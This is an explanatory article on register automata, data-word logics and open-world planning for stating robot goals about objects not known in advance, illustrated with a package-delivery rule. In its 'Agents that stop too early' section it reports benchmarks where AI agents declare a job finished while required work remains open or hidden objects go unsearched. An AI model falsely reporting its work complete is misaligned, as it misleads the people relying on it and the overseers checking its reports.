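# Register automata and data-word logics for agent goals over unknown sets of objects

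## Goals about objects not known in advance

Register automata and data-word logics are formal languages for rules about objects that nobody can list beforehand. For example, a warehouse robot might be told to "deliver every package you find" by someone who does not know how many packages it will find or which ones. The instruction still has a clear meaning, and stating it exactly is useful for checking the robot's program or computing one. The usual tools for this, finite automata and temporal logic, assume a fixed, finite list of possible events. Register automata and data-word logics can store an object's name and compare it with names that appear later, even when there are infinitely many possible names.

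Instructions of this kind are ordinary. Amazon is piloting a version of its Proteus warehouse robot that workers direct in plain language, and plans to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the running example of a mobile robot that should take any dirty cup it finds to the kitchen. But the vocabulary it defines for the robot consists of eight places and zones (kitchen, lab, charger and so on), with no entry for any cup.

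### Finite automata and temporal logic

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a table of transitions. It reads a sequence of letters from left to right, changing state according to the table, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state. Here the letters are events, such as "find package 1". A deterministic automaton has exactly one run on each sequence, while a nondeterministic automaton may have several and accepts if at least one of them ends in an accepting state.

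Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for the verification of programs in 1977, describes sequences by formulas instead. Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, and it adds four main operators:

- X φ holds if φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
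- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators specify only the order of events. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that they do not by themselves set durations in seconds, so a goal to "eventually" deliver a package is satisfied even if the robot delivers it next year.

For a single package the instruction becomes G(find₁ → F deliver₁): whenever the robot finds package 1, it delivers package 1 later. Tumova and colleagues list this shape, a request followed by a response, among the common LTL patterns. If there are n packages and their names are known, the goal is one copy per package:

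G(find₁ → F deliver₁) ∧ G(find₂ → F deliver₂) ∧ … ∧ G(findₙ → F deliverₙ)

Rule A is the goal that the robot later delivers every package it finds. *Synthesis of Data Word Transducers* (Exibard, Filiot and Reynier, 2019) uses a conjunction of the same form for a server that must grant every request, with one conjunct for each client.

Rule A requires the robot to deliver the same package that it found. The formula G(find → F deliver), with one proposition for finding any package and one for delivering any package, avoids the copies but is too weak to express this requirement. A robot that finds ten packages and then delivers only the tenth satisfies the formula, because a delivery follows every find.

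So the propositions need names in them. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, built a translator from plain instructions to LTL that runs on a Raspberry Pi 5. Its propositions come either from the system, for example from a known map, or from the instruction, where a template turns "street 5" into the proposition street_5. The instruction "Deliver every package you find" contains no package name for a template to use.

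### What a list of packages costs

Suppose the list does exist. The formula grows gently, by one conjunct per package. The automaton grows much faster.

Each state of an automaton for Rule A can be a set of pending packages, those the robot has found but not yet delivered. Reading "find i" adds i to the set, reading "deliver i" removes it, and the automaton accepts when the set is empty. A list of n packages has 2ⁿ subsets, so this automaton has 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for 10 packages and 1,048,576 for 20.

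No deterministic automaton can check Rule A with fewer than 2ⁿ states. Take two different sets of packages, S and T. They differ in at least one package, so call it i and let S be the set that contains it. Let one run begin by finding exactly the packages in S and another by finding exactly those in T, and then let both deliver exactly the packages in T. The second run meets Rule A because nothing is pending, but the first breaks it because i is still pending. If the automaton were in the same state after both beginnings, it would accept both runs or reject both. It must therefore be in a different state after finding each of the 2ⁿ possible sets.

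Nondeterminism does not reduce the number of states either. For each set S, the sequence "find everything in S, deliver everything in S" meets Rule A, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. The states these runs reach at the halfway point must differ from set to set. If the runs for two different sets S and T shared a halfway state, swapping their second halves would give accepting runs on "find S, deliver T" and "find T, deliver S", and at least one of these leaves a package behind. *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (Karandikar, Niewerth and Schnoebelen, 2014) uses this argument, called the fooling set technique, on two simpler rules over an alphabet of n letters, "every letter appears at least once" and "no letter appears twice". Each rule needs exactly 2ⁿ states, with or without nondeterminism.

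The number of states matters to an algorithm that has to examine them one at a time, as a simple verification or synthesis procedure does. It matters less to someone programming the robot, which can keep its pending packages in an ordinary list and needs only 20 bits to record which of 20 packages are pending. Symbolic methods handle many states together, which often reduces the problem, but they still need a list of the objects in advance. Exibard and colleagues remarked that their server example assumes a small, finite set of clients, and that they knew of no synthesis tool that could handle large alphabets.

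Without a bound on n, no finite automaton is enough. For any automaton with k states, if n is large enough that 2ⁿ exceeds k, the argument above produces a run with n packages on which the automaton gives the wrong verdict. *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (Piórkowski, 2026) illustrates a second obstacle, the infinite alphabet, with the trivial language of all one-letter words. A finite automaton for this language needs a transition for each letter, so an infinite alphabet requires an infinite transition table. Spelling each package name as a string of digits avoids the second obstacle, since it needs only a finite alphabet, but not the first, since there are still infinitely many pending sets to tell apart.

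### Data words

The solution is to represent the events as a data word, a sequence in which each event has a label from a finite list, here "find" or "deliver", and an identifier, drawn from an infinite set, that names one object. *Graph Reachability and Pebble Automata over Infinite Alphabets* (2011) traces data words to a 2002 paper by Patricia Bouyer, and the study of infinite alphabets to the finite-memory automata of Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez (1994), now called register automata.

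Here is a short run of the warehouse robot as a data word:

| Event | Label | Identifier | Pending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find | p1 | p1 |
| 2 | find | p2 | p1, p2 |
| 3 | deliver | p2 | p1 |
| 4 | find | p3 | p1, p3 |
| 5 | deliver | p1 | p3 |
| 6 | deliver | p3 | none |

The last column is a reading aid and not part of the data word. The run meets Rule A because each of the three finds has a later delivery with the same identifier.

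In the basic setting, two identifiers can only be tested for equality. They have no order, and the name p2 does not indicate that it came second. Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, therefore leave identifiers out of the definition of a data word and record only which positions share one. In the example, events 1 and 5 belong together, as do 2 and 3, and 4 and 6. Renaming p1, p2 and p3 to any three other distinct names changes nothing that a rule could detect. So although the supply of names is infinite, there are only finitely many essentially different data words of each length. For six events, there are 203 ways to group the positions and 64 ways to label them, giving 12,992 data words.

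### Runs that end and runs that do not

LTL originally described infinite sequences, which suit a server or an operating system that should never stop. *Time to Reason* (2026) argues that runs that end but have no fixed maximum length are more natural for planning and for the analysis of business processes. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) is the version of the logic for runs of this kind, such as a robot's shift.

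The choice between complete and never-ending runs changes what counts as a failure. If the example ends after event 5, it breaks Rule A because p3 is still in the robot's hands, but if the same events only begin a never-ending run, they break nothing yet. No opening stretch of a never-ending run can show whether the run satisfies Rule A, because a missing delivery may still come, and the robot may later find another object that it never delivers.

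A robot that runs forever can deliver every package and satisfy Rule A even though, from the first event on, some package is always pending. For example, it could find p1, find p2, deliver p1, find p3, deliver p2, find p4, deliver p3, and so on. Requiring that nothing be pending, which works at the end of a shift, would wrongly reject this run. Infinite runs have no last state to check, so automata for them use conditions such as Büchi's, which accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The 2ⁿ bound still holds if the robot can idle, because the same splicing argument applies to runs in which it idles forever after the deliveries.

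### Decidable and undecidable

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program halts with the correct answer on every instance, and undecidable otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains why Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is undecidable. If it were decidable, one could write a program D that takes the code of any program P and halts exactly when P does not halt on its own code. Given its own code, D would then halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

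An undecidable problem may still have a program that confirms every "yes" answer. Suppose we want to know whether any finite run satisfies a given rule about packages. A program can check all data words of length one, then all those of length two, and so on, since each length has only finitely many up to renaming. The search finds a suitable run if one exists, but otherwise it continues forever unless a theorem gives a length beyond which it need not look. When the problem is undecidable, no program can compute such a length for every rule.

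If a tool for verifying a robot has run for a week without an answer, it may be an hour from finishing or it may never finish, and no general method can tell which. Winkler (2025), in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*, gives a procedure for finding a strategy for an agent whose rules may compare current values with values from one step earlier. For example, a computing customer must set a resource limit today that will still cover tomorrow's demand. Whether a strategy exists is undecidable even when the values are integers and the rules only compare them with one another or with constants. Any strategy the procedure returns is correct, and it finds a strategy whenever one of bounded length exists. Otherwise it may run forever, except on certain restricted classes of rules, where it always halts.

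For data words, small changes can make a decidable problem undecidable. Demri and Lazić studied an extension of LTL with registers, memory cells that each hold one identifier for later comparison. With one register, only forward-looking operators, and finite runs, it is decidable whether any run satisfies a formula, though the running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The problem becomes undecidable with any one of these changes: adding a second register, allowing operators that look back, or allowing infinite runs.

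### From the goal to a working robot

Putting Rule A into practice first requires a language that can express the goal. For a known list of packages, LTL can express it with the conjunction above. The next question is whether any run can meet the goal, especially since Rule A rarely comes alone. A warehouse may also forbid duplicate deliveries or insist on a certain order (Rules B to F are demands of this kind). *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) restates the known result that this second problem, satisfiability, is PSPACE-complete for LTL on finite traces. This means that a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory.

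Even if some run can meet a set of rules, a particular robot may still break them. Model checking tests whether every run of a given controller meets the rules, and synthesis looks for a controller that meets them whatever the surroundings do. Tumova and colleagues describe both problems as generally decidable for LTL. Synthesis requires more computation. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives its complexity on finite traces as 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

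With a known list of objects, every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which a monitor can run while the robot works. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) builds on this equivalence. A designer who trains the robot by trial and error must also turn the goal into rewards. If the list is known, the designer can use a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. A reward machine that gives a reward whenever the last pending package arrives needs the same 2ⁿ states.

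## Settling what the instruction means

The instruction "Deliver every package you find" leaves open whether the robot must search for packages and whether it may abandon one that is hard to reach. It also relies on someone being able to tell whether a delivered package is the one the robot found. Whoever writes the formula decides these points, knowingly or not, so it helps to settle them in words first.

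### Six rules for one robot

The table sets Rule A beside Rules B to F, each with a complete run that meets the rule and one that breaks it.

| Rule | Requirement | A run that meets it | A run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The robot later delivers every package it finds | find p1, find p2, deliver p2, deliver p1 | find p1, find p2, deliver p2 |
| B | The robot finds no package twice and delivers none twice | find p1, deliver p1, find p2 | find p1, deliver p1, deliver p1 |
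| C | The robot delivers only packages it found earlier | find p1, deliver p1 | deliver p1, find p1 |
| D | The robot reports "depot empty" only when nothing it has found is still undelivered | find p1, deliver p1, report | find p1, report, deliver p1 |
| E | The robot delivers packages in the order in which it found them | find p1, find p2, deliver p1, deliver p2 | find p1, find p2, deliver p2, deliver p1 |
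| F | The robot takes each package to the address on its label | find p1 for a1, deliver p1 to a1 | find p1 for a1, deliver p1 to a2 |

Every event in a data word carries an identifier. A "depot empty" report is not about any particular package, so it can carry any identifier, and the rules ignore that identifier. In Rule F, each event has two identifiers, one for the package and one for the address.

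Whoever writes the rule must decide how to treat repeated finds of the same package. If the robot finds p1, delivers it and then finds it again, Rule A requires another delivery, because every find needs a later one. Rule A also allows two finds of p1 followed by a single delivery. Rule B excludes both cases, but it also stops the robot from handling a package that a customer sends back, unless the returned package gets a new identifier.

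Rule E compares only packages that the robot delivers, so a run that finds p1 and p2 and delivers only p2 meets it. A stricter version, modelled on a queue, would forbid delivering p2 while p1 is waiting. The two versions agree on every run that also meets Rules A and B.

### A robot that never looks

A robot that stays on its charger all day finds nothing, so it has nothing to deliver, and its empty run meets Rule A. It meets the other five rules too. It could report "depot empty" first thing in the morning without breaking Rule D, which concerns only packages the robot has already found. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a rule of the form "if this happens, that must follow" holds because the first part never happens.

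*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple test for vacuity in rules with time limits. The test builds a new formula stating that the rule's condition never occurs. For Rule A this formula is G ¬find, and any run that satisfies it meets Rule A vacuously. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues and describes vacuity checks as a standard step in commercial model checkers. It reports no equivalent for AI agents, where the surrounding software often decides that a task is complete by running a command or a set of tests.

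The test flags the idle robot, but it also flags a robot that searched the whole depot and found it empty. To tell the two apart, the run has to record the searching.

Suppose a map divides the depot into k zones, and the robot logs an event whenever it finishes searching one. The search condition is then

F search₁ ∧ F search₂ ∧ … ∧ F searchₖ

Plain LTL is enough because the zones, unlike the packages, are on a list. The idle robot now fails, and the robot that searched an empty depot passes. If "depot empty" is to be true when the robot reports it, Rule D needs a similar repair so that the robot may report only after it has searched every zone and delivered everything it found.

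This repair relies on two assumptions. The first is that searching a zone produces a find event for every package in it. *Visual Thinking* (2026), a system for locating hard-to-find objects in images, instructs its model that covering every pixel does not prove the search is complete. The second is that no package arrives in a zone after the robot has searched it. On an infinite run, a designer can relax the second assumption by requiring the robot to search each zone infinitely often (G F search₁, and so on).

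If the rooms are also unknown, the robot has no list of zones either. "Search every room you find" has the same form as Rule A, and a robot that never leaves its starting point also satisfies it vacuously. The chain of instructions has to end with one that refers to something known beforehand, such as "drive to the far end of the corridor".

### Open world quantified goals

A robot built at Arizona State and Indiana Universities drove down a hallway to deliver supplies at the far end, and on the way it had to report any injured people in the rooms on either side. Nobody knew how many injured people there were. *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) treats the reporting task as a conditional goal, "if P is true initially, achieve G", applied to every person in the building.

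The condition is about the victims in the building at the start, whether or not the robot finds them. An idle robot would fail this goal if the building held a victim, but the failure could not be detected from the robot's own record of events. Rule A, by contrast, can be checked from the record of a finished run, but it does not apply to packages the robot never finds.

The simplest way to handle such a goal would be to sense everything first and plan afterwards. Talamadupula and colleagues reject this because a robot that does not know how many objects exist does not know when to stop sensing. Preparing a plan for every contingency is no better, as Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, explain, since it needs a branch for every possible door and then for every possible room. Their alternative is the open world quantified goal,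 which has five parts:

| Part | Role | In "report all victims" |
|---|---|---|
| F | The type of object to go through one by one | Zones |
| S | The type of object to look for | Humans |
| P | The closure condition, true once the robot has looked | The robot has looked for a human in this zone |
| C | Facts that hold of the objects it is looking for | The human is injured and is in this zone |
| G | The goal for each such object | Report the human; reward 100, soft |

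The underlying planner, SapaReplan, makes the closed-world assumption, so it treats the objects on its list as the only ones that exist. It would never send the robot into a room to look for a person who is not on the list. The system therefore adds a placeholder person for each room. For zone1 it adds human!1, the assumed facts that human!1 is injured and in zone1, and a goal, worth 100 units, of reporting human!1. It does the same for zone2 with human!2. The planner now has a reason to send the robot into both rooms.

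The planner hands over its plan only up to the action that makes the closure condition true, which is looking around the room. Once the robot has looked, the system deletes the placeholder's facts and goal. If the robot has seen a real victim, the planner makes a new plan to report that person. Without a closure condition, the planner would keep sending the robot back to rooms it had already searched. Because each zone gets one placeholder, the planner assigns every unsearched room the value of a room with exactly one victim.

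The closure condition serves the same purpose as the search condition, but applies to one room at a time. Whether the robot must meet it depends on whether the goal is hard or soft. Each goal has a reward for achieving it and a penalty for missing it, and the planner maximises total rewards minus penalties and the costs of its actions. A hard goal has an infinite penalty, so every acceptable plan achieves it. A soft goal has a finite penalty, possibly zero, and the planner drops it when pursuing it would lower the total. Rules A to F are all hard in this sense, since a run either meets them or breaks them. Someone who wants the robot to leave a package that has fallen behind a rack needs either a soft goal or a rule with an exception.

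### The hallway trial

Talamadupula and colleagues tested the system on a Pioneer P3-AT, a small wheeled robot, in a hallway with three rooms. The first room had a green box representing an injured person, the second had a blue box representing a healthy person, and the third was empty. Reaching the end of the hallway was always a hard goal. The team varied four factors with two values each, giving 16 runs: whether the deadline was 100 or 200 time units, whether actions had costs, whether reporting victims earned a reward, and whether the reporting goal was hard or soft.

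| Reporting goal | Deadline 100 | Deadline 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, with reward | Enters room 1, reports the victim, skips the other rooms (2 runs) | Enters all three rooms, reports the victim (2 runs) |
| Soft, no reward | Enters no room (2 runs) | Enters no room (2 runs) |
| Hard, with or without reward | Enters room 1, reports the victim, then has no plan that meets every hard goal (4 runs) | Enters all three rooms, reports the victim (4 runs) |

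The robot never reported the healthy person. In the four of 16 runs with a soft goal and no reward, it ignored the rooms, so it found no victim and left none unreported. With the hard goal and the short deadline, no plan after the first room could both search the remaining rooms and reach the end of the hallway in time.

The team included action costs to show that expensive sensing discourages the search, but every run with costs had the same outcome as the matching run without them. The trial shows that the parts work together, but with one run per setting and a single victim, it does not measure how reliably the robot finds people. Planning usually took less than a second and was not noticeably slower on a test problem with ten doors.

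### Later planners for open worlds

The placeholder method makes one optimistic guess per room, which gives a crude picture of a building. In *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel, Burns and colleagues describe this method as planning with a single optimistic sample, and they use many samples instead. Before each step, their program generates a set of complete hypothetical buildings, with floor plans and victims, that agree with everything the robot has seen so far. It tries each available action in each building, works out the best plan from there, and picks the action with the lowest average cost.

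Hindsight optimization benefits from good expectations about where people are. In simulated buildings with victims spread evenly, a hand-written program that explored one branch at a time did best. Hindsight optimization did better when the victims were concentrated in one part of the building and the planner had this information. On a real robot in a 20-metre hallway with three victims, it found at most one victim in a minute. In ten minutes, it found all three in three of ten runs according to the results table, but in only two according to the text. The robot returned by the deadline every time, so a robot that meets its hard goal may still miss people.

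Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, criticise the 2010 planner for ignoring uncertainty about an object's properties, and for replanning when it discovers something new but not when a plan fails. Their robot keeps probabilities for each object's type, position, colour and weight. Given the goal of putting a heavy green can on the desk, it lifts a green can, feels that it is light, and searches elsewhere for another. Because this goal is about *some* object, the robot can stop searching as soon as it finds a can that fits the description. If the goal were about *every* such can, finding one would not tell the robot that it could stop.

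### Agents that stop too early

Recent benchmarks include goals about every object. *UniETP* (2026), a household planning benchmark, allows "every", ordering in time and counting in its goal formulas. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) tests agents on finding all objects of a category without knowing how many there are. Their training beforehand can include tasks that state the number.

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder et al., 2026) tested five frontier models on controlling a simulated robot in kitchens, with instructions that left out something the robot needed to discover. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23% of episodes. Its success rate was 30% on sorting every cube whose painted faces fit a rule, and 10% on picking out every parcel of unusual weight. In another task, the robot had to collect two or three named items from anywhere in the kitchen, and the five models together succeeded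 in one of 250 episodes.

For the three strongest models, missing evidence explains 43–46% of failures, while execution errors explain 18–21%. In over a quarter of all failures, an object the task required stayed hidden in a drawer, cabinet, box or cover that the robot never opened, although it had typically seen the hiding place five or more times. These robots looked around but declared the job finished too soon. GPT-6 Astra almost always submitted a result, and 27% of its submissions were correct.

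Agents that work with text and databases make similar mistakes. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that fetched the first 100 products of a catalogue, saw none that qualified, and concluded that none existed. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long cases on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. A check like Rule D would catch this error if the open work was already on record. It would not help with the catalogue, because the agent had no record of the products it never fetched.

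*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 research questions, many of which ask for complete lists. It identifies the underlying difficulty as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "it does not exist". The best system in the paper's January comparison answered 66% of the questions fully correctly. By August, OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many models, had used its own search settings on the same benchmark and reported 77.0% for Claude Opus 5.

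### Who writes the record

All six rules apply to a record of events, so someone has to decide when an event is recorded. "Find" could mean that a package appears in a camera image, that the robot's software recognises it, or that the robot scans its label. Under the second definition, driving past a package without recognising it does not count as a violation. Liu and colleagues count an object as observed once it is visible in any camera view the model receives. By that standard, about a tenth of the failures involved a target in full view that the robot never acted on.

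Each event also needs an identifier. If packages have barcodes, whoever prints the labels can make sure that no two are alike. Otherwise the robot has to assign identifiers itself. On the hallway robot, the perception software attached a name to every box and doorway it reported. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot gives each new object an internal index. In their worked example, it treats a can as new because the can is far enough from the objects already indexed. If somebody moved a can while the robot was looking elsewhere, a test like this could count it twice.

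Two kinds of error can follow. In a split, one package gets two names. The robot finds a package and delivers it, but the record reads "find p1, deliver p2", which breaks Rules A and C although the robot did nothing wrong. In a merge, two packages share a name. The robot finds two packages and delivers one, and the record reads "find p1, find p1, deliver p1". This meets Rule A even though the second package stays in the depot.

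The direction of the error depends on the form of the rule. Rules A, C and D each require that a matching event exist. A split removes matches, so it can raise false alarms but never hide a violation, and a merge does the reverse. Rules B and F forbid certain pairs of events about the same package, so for them the effects swap:

| Rules | One package gets two names | Two packages get one name |
|---|---|---|
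| A, C, D | False alarms | Missed violations |
| B, F | Missed violations | False alarms |
| E | Either | Either |

Checking Rule B is therefore useful even where duplicates do no harm. In the merge above, the check raises an alarm about a package found twice, which prompts someone to look. It cannot catch every merge, because if the robot finds one package and delivers a different one under the same name, the record is "find p1, deliver p1", which satisfies both rules.

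These errors occur in practice. Gupta and colleagues observed splits, in which agents failed to recognise two entries as the same thing and so produced inflated lists. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on instructions that fit two records equally well, with the same name but different identifiers. Most of the 36 older agents stopped instead of guessing when the search listed both records, but when it showed only one and gave the count, most acted on that record. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, opened the other record. *RoboFind* (2026) builds an identity check into a four-legged robot that searches for the belongings of people who are blind or have low vision. The robot stops searching only when it has verified that the object is the particular one the person wants, and in tests this succeeded more often than stopping at the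 first candidate.

### When a name is not enough

Rules A to E can be checked by testing only whether two identifiers are the same. This includes Rule E, because the order it refers to is the order of the events. By contrast, a rule such as "deliver the package with the earliest due date first" involves ordering the values themselves, so it needs identifiers with an order.

For Rule F, if the warehouse has a short, fixed list of loading docks, the dock can become part of the label, as in "deliver to dock 3", and one identifier per event is enough. Addresses that can't be listed in advance need a second identifier, which can make satisfiability undecidable. If the packages are interchangeable and ten finds require any ten deliveries, a counter can replace the identifiers.

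## Register automata and which kinds can express the goal

To enforce Rule A, an automaton must check whether each delivered package was found earlier. A finite automaton cannot compare identifiers, so *Finite-Memory Automata* (Kaminski and Francez, 1994) adds a fixed number of registers. *Regular Expressions for Languages over Infinite Alphabets* (Kaminski and Tan, 2006) describes each register as either empty or holding one identifier. Whether a fixed number of registers is enough for an unknown number of packages depends on how the automaton combines its runs.

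### States, registers, tests and assignments

A register automaton has finitely many states (one initial, some accepting), k registers and a finite table of transitions. In Exibard and colleagues' version, each transition specifies the current state, a label, a test, the registers to overwrite and the next state. The test combines comparisons of the form "the current identifier equals the one in register r", using *and*, *or* and *not*. On each event, the automaton takes a transition from its current state whose label and test match the event, copies the current identifier into the specified registers, and moves to the next state. The table contains no package names, so a finite table can handle infinitely many of them.

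The one-register automaton below checks that the robot later delivers the *first* package it finds, which is a weaker rule than Rule A. It starts in the state "start", and its accepting states are "start" and "done".

| State | Label | Test | Store the identifier? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | deliver | none | no | start |
| start | find | none | yes | wait |
| wait | find | none | no | wait |
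| wait | deliver | differs from the register | no | wait |
| wait | deliver | equals the register | no | done |
| done | any | none | no | done |

On the six-event run from the beginning, it behaves as follows:

| Event | State afterwards | Register |
|---|---|---|
| find p1 | wait | p1 |
| find p2 | wait | p1 |
| deliver p2 | wait | p1 |
| find p3 | wait | p1 |
| deliver p1 | done | p1 |
| deliver p3 | done | p1 |

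The automaton accepts. It would also accept if the robot kept p3 forever, because the register never holds p3.

An automaton with k registers can check Rule A for any robot that never has more than k packages pending. It stores each new find in a free register and frees the register on delivery. It needs one state for each set of occupied registers, plus one for runs that exceed the limit. For a limit of five packages, that makes 33 states, however many packages the robot handles in its lifetime. A package counts as pending once the robot finds it, even if the robot isn't carrying it, so a robot that reads ten labels on one shelf already has ten pending.

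This automaton is deterministic, and *Efficient Nominal Automata Computation with Strong Nominal Sets* (2026) notes that efficient algorithms exist for minimising deterministic register automata and for testing whether two of them accept the same data words. The paper also works with nominal automata, an equivalent formulation that describes states by how they change when one permutes the identifiers.

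Papers define register automata differently. Some let two registers hold the same identifier, some start with empty registers, and some do neither. According to *Star Complexity of Parikh Images of Languages over Infinite Alphabets* (2026), these conventions do not change what the automata can express. They can, however, change the number of registers needed. Demri and Lazić point out that an automaton with n+1 registers in the 1994 style has an equivalent alternating automaton with n registers in their style. Several problems are decidable for one register and undecidable for two, so readers should check which convention a theorem uses.

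### Four ways to combine runs

When several transitions fit the same event, the runs that result may disagree. Universal and alternating automata settle the disagreement differently from nondeterministic ones.

| Kind | It accepts a data word when |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | its only run accepts |
| Nondeterministic | at least one run accepts |
| Universal | every run accepts |
| Alternating | the player who wants acceptance can win the game described below |

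Demri and Lazić define alternating automata by a game between two players, "automaton" and "pathfinder". The player "automaton" chooses how to continue at branchings marked "or" and aims for acceptance, while "pathfinder" chooses at branchings marked "and" and aims for rejection. A nondeterministic automaton has only "or" branchings, and a universal one has only "and" branchings. The abbreviation URA means "universal register automaton" in some papers and "unambiguous register automaton" in others.

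An automaton's language is the set of words it accepts. For a finite list of letters, all four kinds of automaton recognise the same languages, so the choice between them affects only the size of the automaton. With registers, the four kinds no longer all recognise the same languages, and Rule A is enough to show this.

### Why k registers are too few

No nondeterministic register automaton expresses Rule A, however many states and registers it has. The proof uses a symmetry of all register automata, which *Pumping Constants for Infinite Alphabets* (Danieli, 2026) restates from the 1994 paper. If we apply the same permutation to the identifiers in a data word and in the registers, a run remains a run through the same states, because the automaton only tests identifiers for equality and a permutation does not change which identifiers are equal.

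Suppose that some nondeterministic automaton with k registers accepted exactly the runs that meet Rule A. Let the robot find k+1 different packages and then deliver all of them:

find p₁, …, find pₖ₊₁, deliver p₁, …, deliver pₖ₊₁

This data word meets Rule A, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. After the last find in that run, the k registers hold at most k identifiers, so at least one of the k+1 packages, say p, is in no register. Let q be an identifier that occurs neither in the data word nor in a register.

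Now suppose we swap p and q in all events and registers after the stopping point. No register holds p or q at that point, so the altered second half still fits onto the original first half. Every equality test gives the same result as before, so the automaton passes through the same states and accepts. But the robot now delivers q, which it never found, and leaves p behind, so the automaton has accepted a run that breaks Rule A.

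For example, if a one-register automaton accepts "find p1, find p2, deliver p1, deliver p2" and its register holds p2 after the second find, it must also accept "find p1, find p2, deliver p9, deliver p2".

This argument holds however many states the automaton has, unlike the 2ⁿ bound for a fixed list of packages. Deterministic automata are a special case, so they fail too. The proof also covers runs in which the robot idles forever after its last delivery, because the altered run visits the same states infinitely often. Exibard and colleagues report the same limitation for their request-granting server when the number of clients is unbounded.

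### One register and many runs

A universal automaton, by contrast, can express Rule A with a single register. It runs the automaton for the first package, starting a new run at every find. Its initial state, "watch", has two transitions for a find. One stays in "watch", and the other stores the identifier and goes to "wait". On any other event the automaton stays in "watch". The states "wait" and "done" work as before, and the accepting states are "watch" and "done".

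On the six-event example, one run stays in "watch" throughout and each find starts another:

| Event | Run that stored p1 | Run that stored p2 | Run that stored p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| find p1 | wait | | |
| find p2 | wait | wait | |
| deliver p2 | wait | done | |
| find p3 | wait | done | wait |
| deliver p1 | done | done | wait |
| deliver p3 | done | done | done |

All four runs end in accepting states, so the automaton accepts. If the record stopped after the fifth event, the run that stored p3 would end in "wait", and the automaton would reject.

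For robots that never stop, the automaton requires every run to visit "watch" or "done" infinitely often. It accepts a robot that always has something pending but eventually delivers each package, because each run that stores a package leaves "wait" when the robot delivers it. If the robot never delivers some package, the run that stored it stays in "wait" forever, and the automaton rejects.

Each run of the universal automaton still holds only one identifier, but together the runs hold the whole list of pending packages. That list can grow without bound, so a program that executes the automaton cannot do so in fixed memory. The automaton is still a finite description of Rule A, and the algorithms in later sections take that description as input.

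### A rule and its violations

The same transitions express the negation of Rule A if the automaton is read as nondeterministic and "wait" is its only accepting state. It then accepts whenever *some* run ends in "wait", which happens exactly when some find has no later delivery of the same package. Such a run picks one find, stores its package in the register and reaches the end of the input without reading a delivery of that package.

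The same exchange works for every register automaton. Not every run accepts exactly when some run rejects, so a universal automaton with k registers for a rule gives a nondeterministic automaton with k registers for the rule's violations. For infinite runs, Exibard and colleagues give each state a number, and a run accepts if the largest number it visits infinitely often is even. Adding one to every number swaps acceptance and rejection. For alternating automata, Demri and Lazić also swap "and" and "or".

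All six rules follow the pattern of Rule A. A universal automaton can express each of them but a nondeterministic one cannot, because each rule applies to every package while a violation involves only one or two.

| Rule | What a violation looks like | Registers that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A | A find with no later delivery of the package | 1 |
| B | Two finds or two deliveries of the same package | 1 |
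| C | A delivery with no earlier find of the package | 1, with guessing |
| D | A find, then a report before the package's delivery | 1 |
| E | Two packages delivered in the opposite order to their finds | 2 |
| F | A find with one address, then a delivery of the package to another | 2 |

For Rule E, the table assumes that the run already meets Rules B and C.

The proof that nondeterministic automata fail changes slightly from rule to rule. For Rules C and D the same run works, with a "depot empty" report at the end for Rule D. For Rule B, the robot finds 2k+2 different packages, and we look at the registers halfway through. Each half of the run contains a package that is in no register at that point. If we swap these two packages in the second half, the robot finds a package from the first half again. For Rules E and F, the robot finds k+2 packages, so two are in no register. Swapping those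 two in the deliveries puts them in the wrong order or sends them to each other's addresses.

### Guessing an identifier in advance

Reversing the order of events and exchanging the labels "find" and "deliver" turns Rule A, "every find has a later delivery", into Rule C, "every delivery has an earlier find". But the automata for Rule A do not carry over to Rule C. An automaton for violations of Rule A can store the package's identifier when it reads the find. In a violation of Rule C, the first relevant event is the delivery, and by then the automaton must already have checked that no earlier find had the same identifier.

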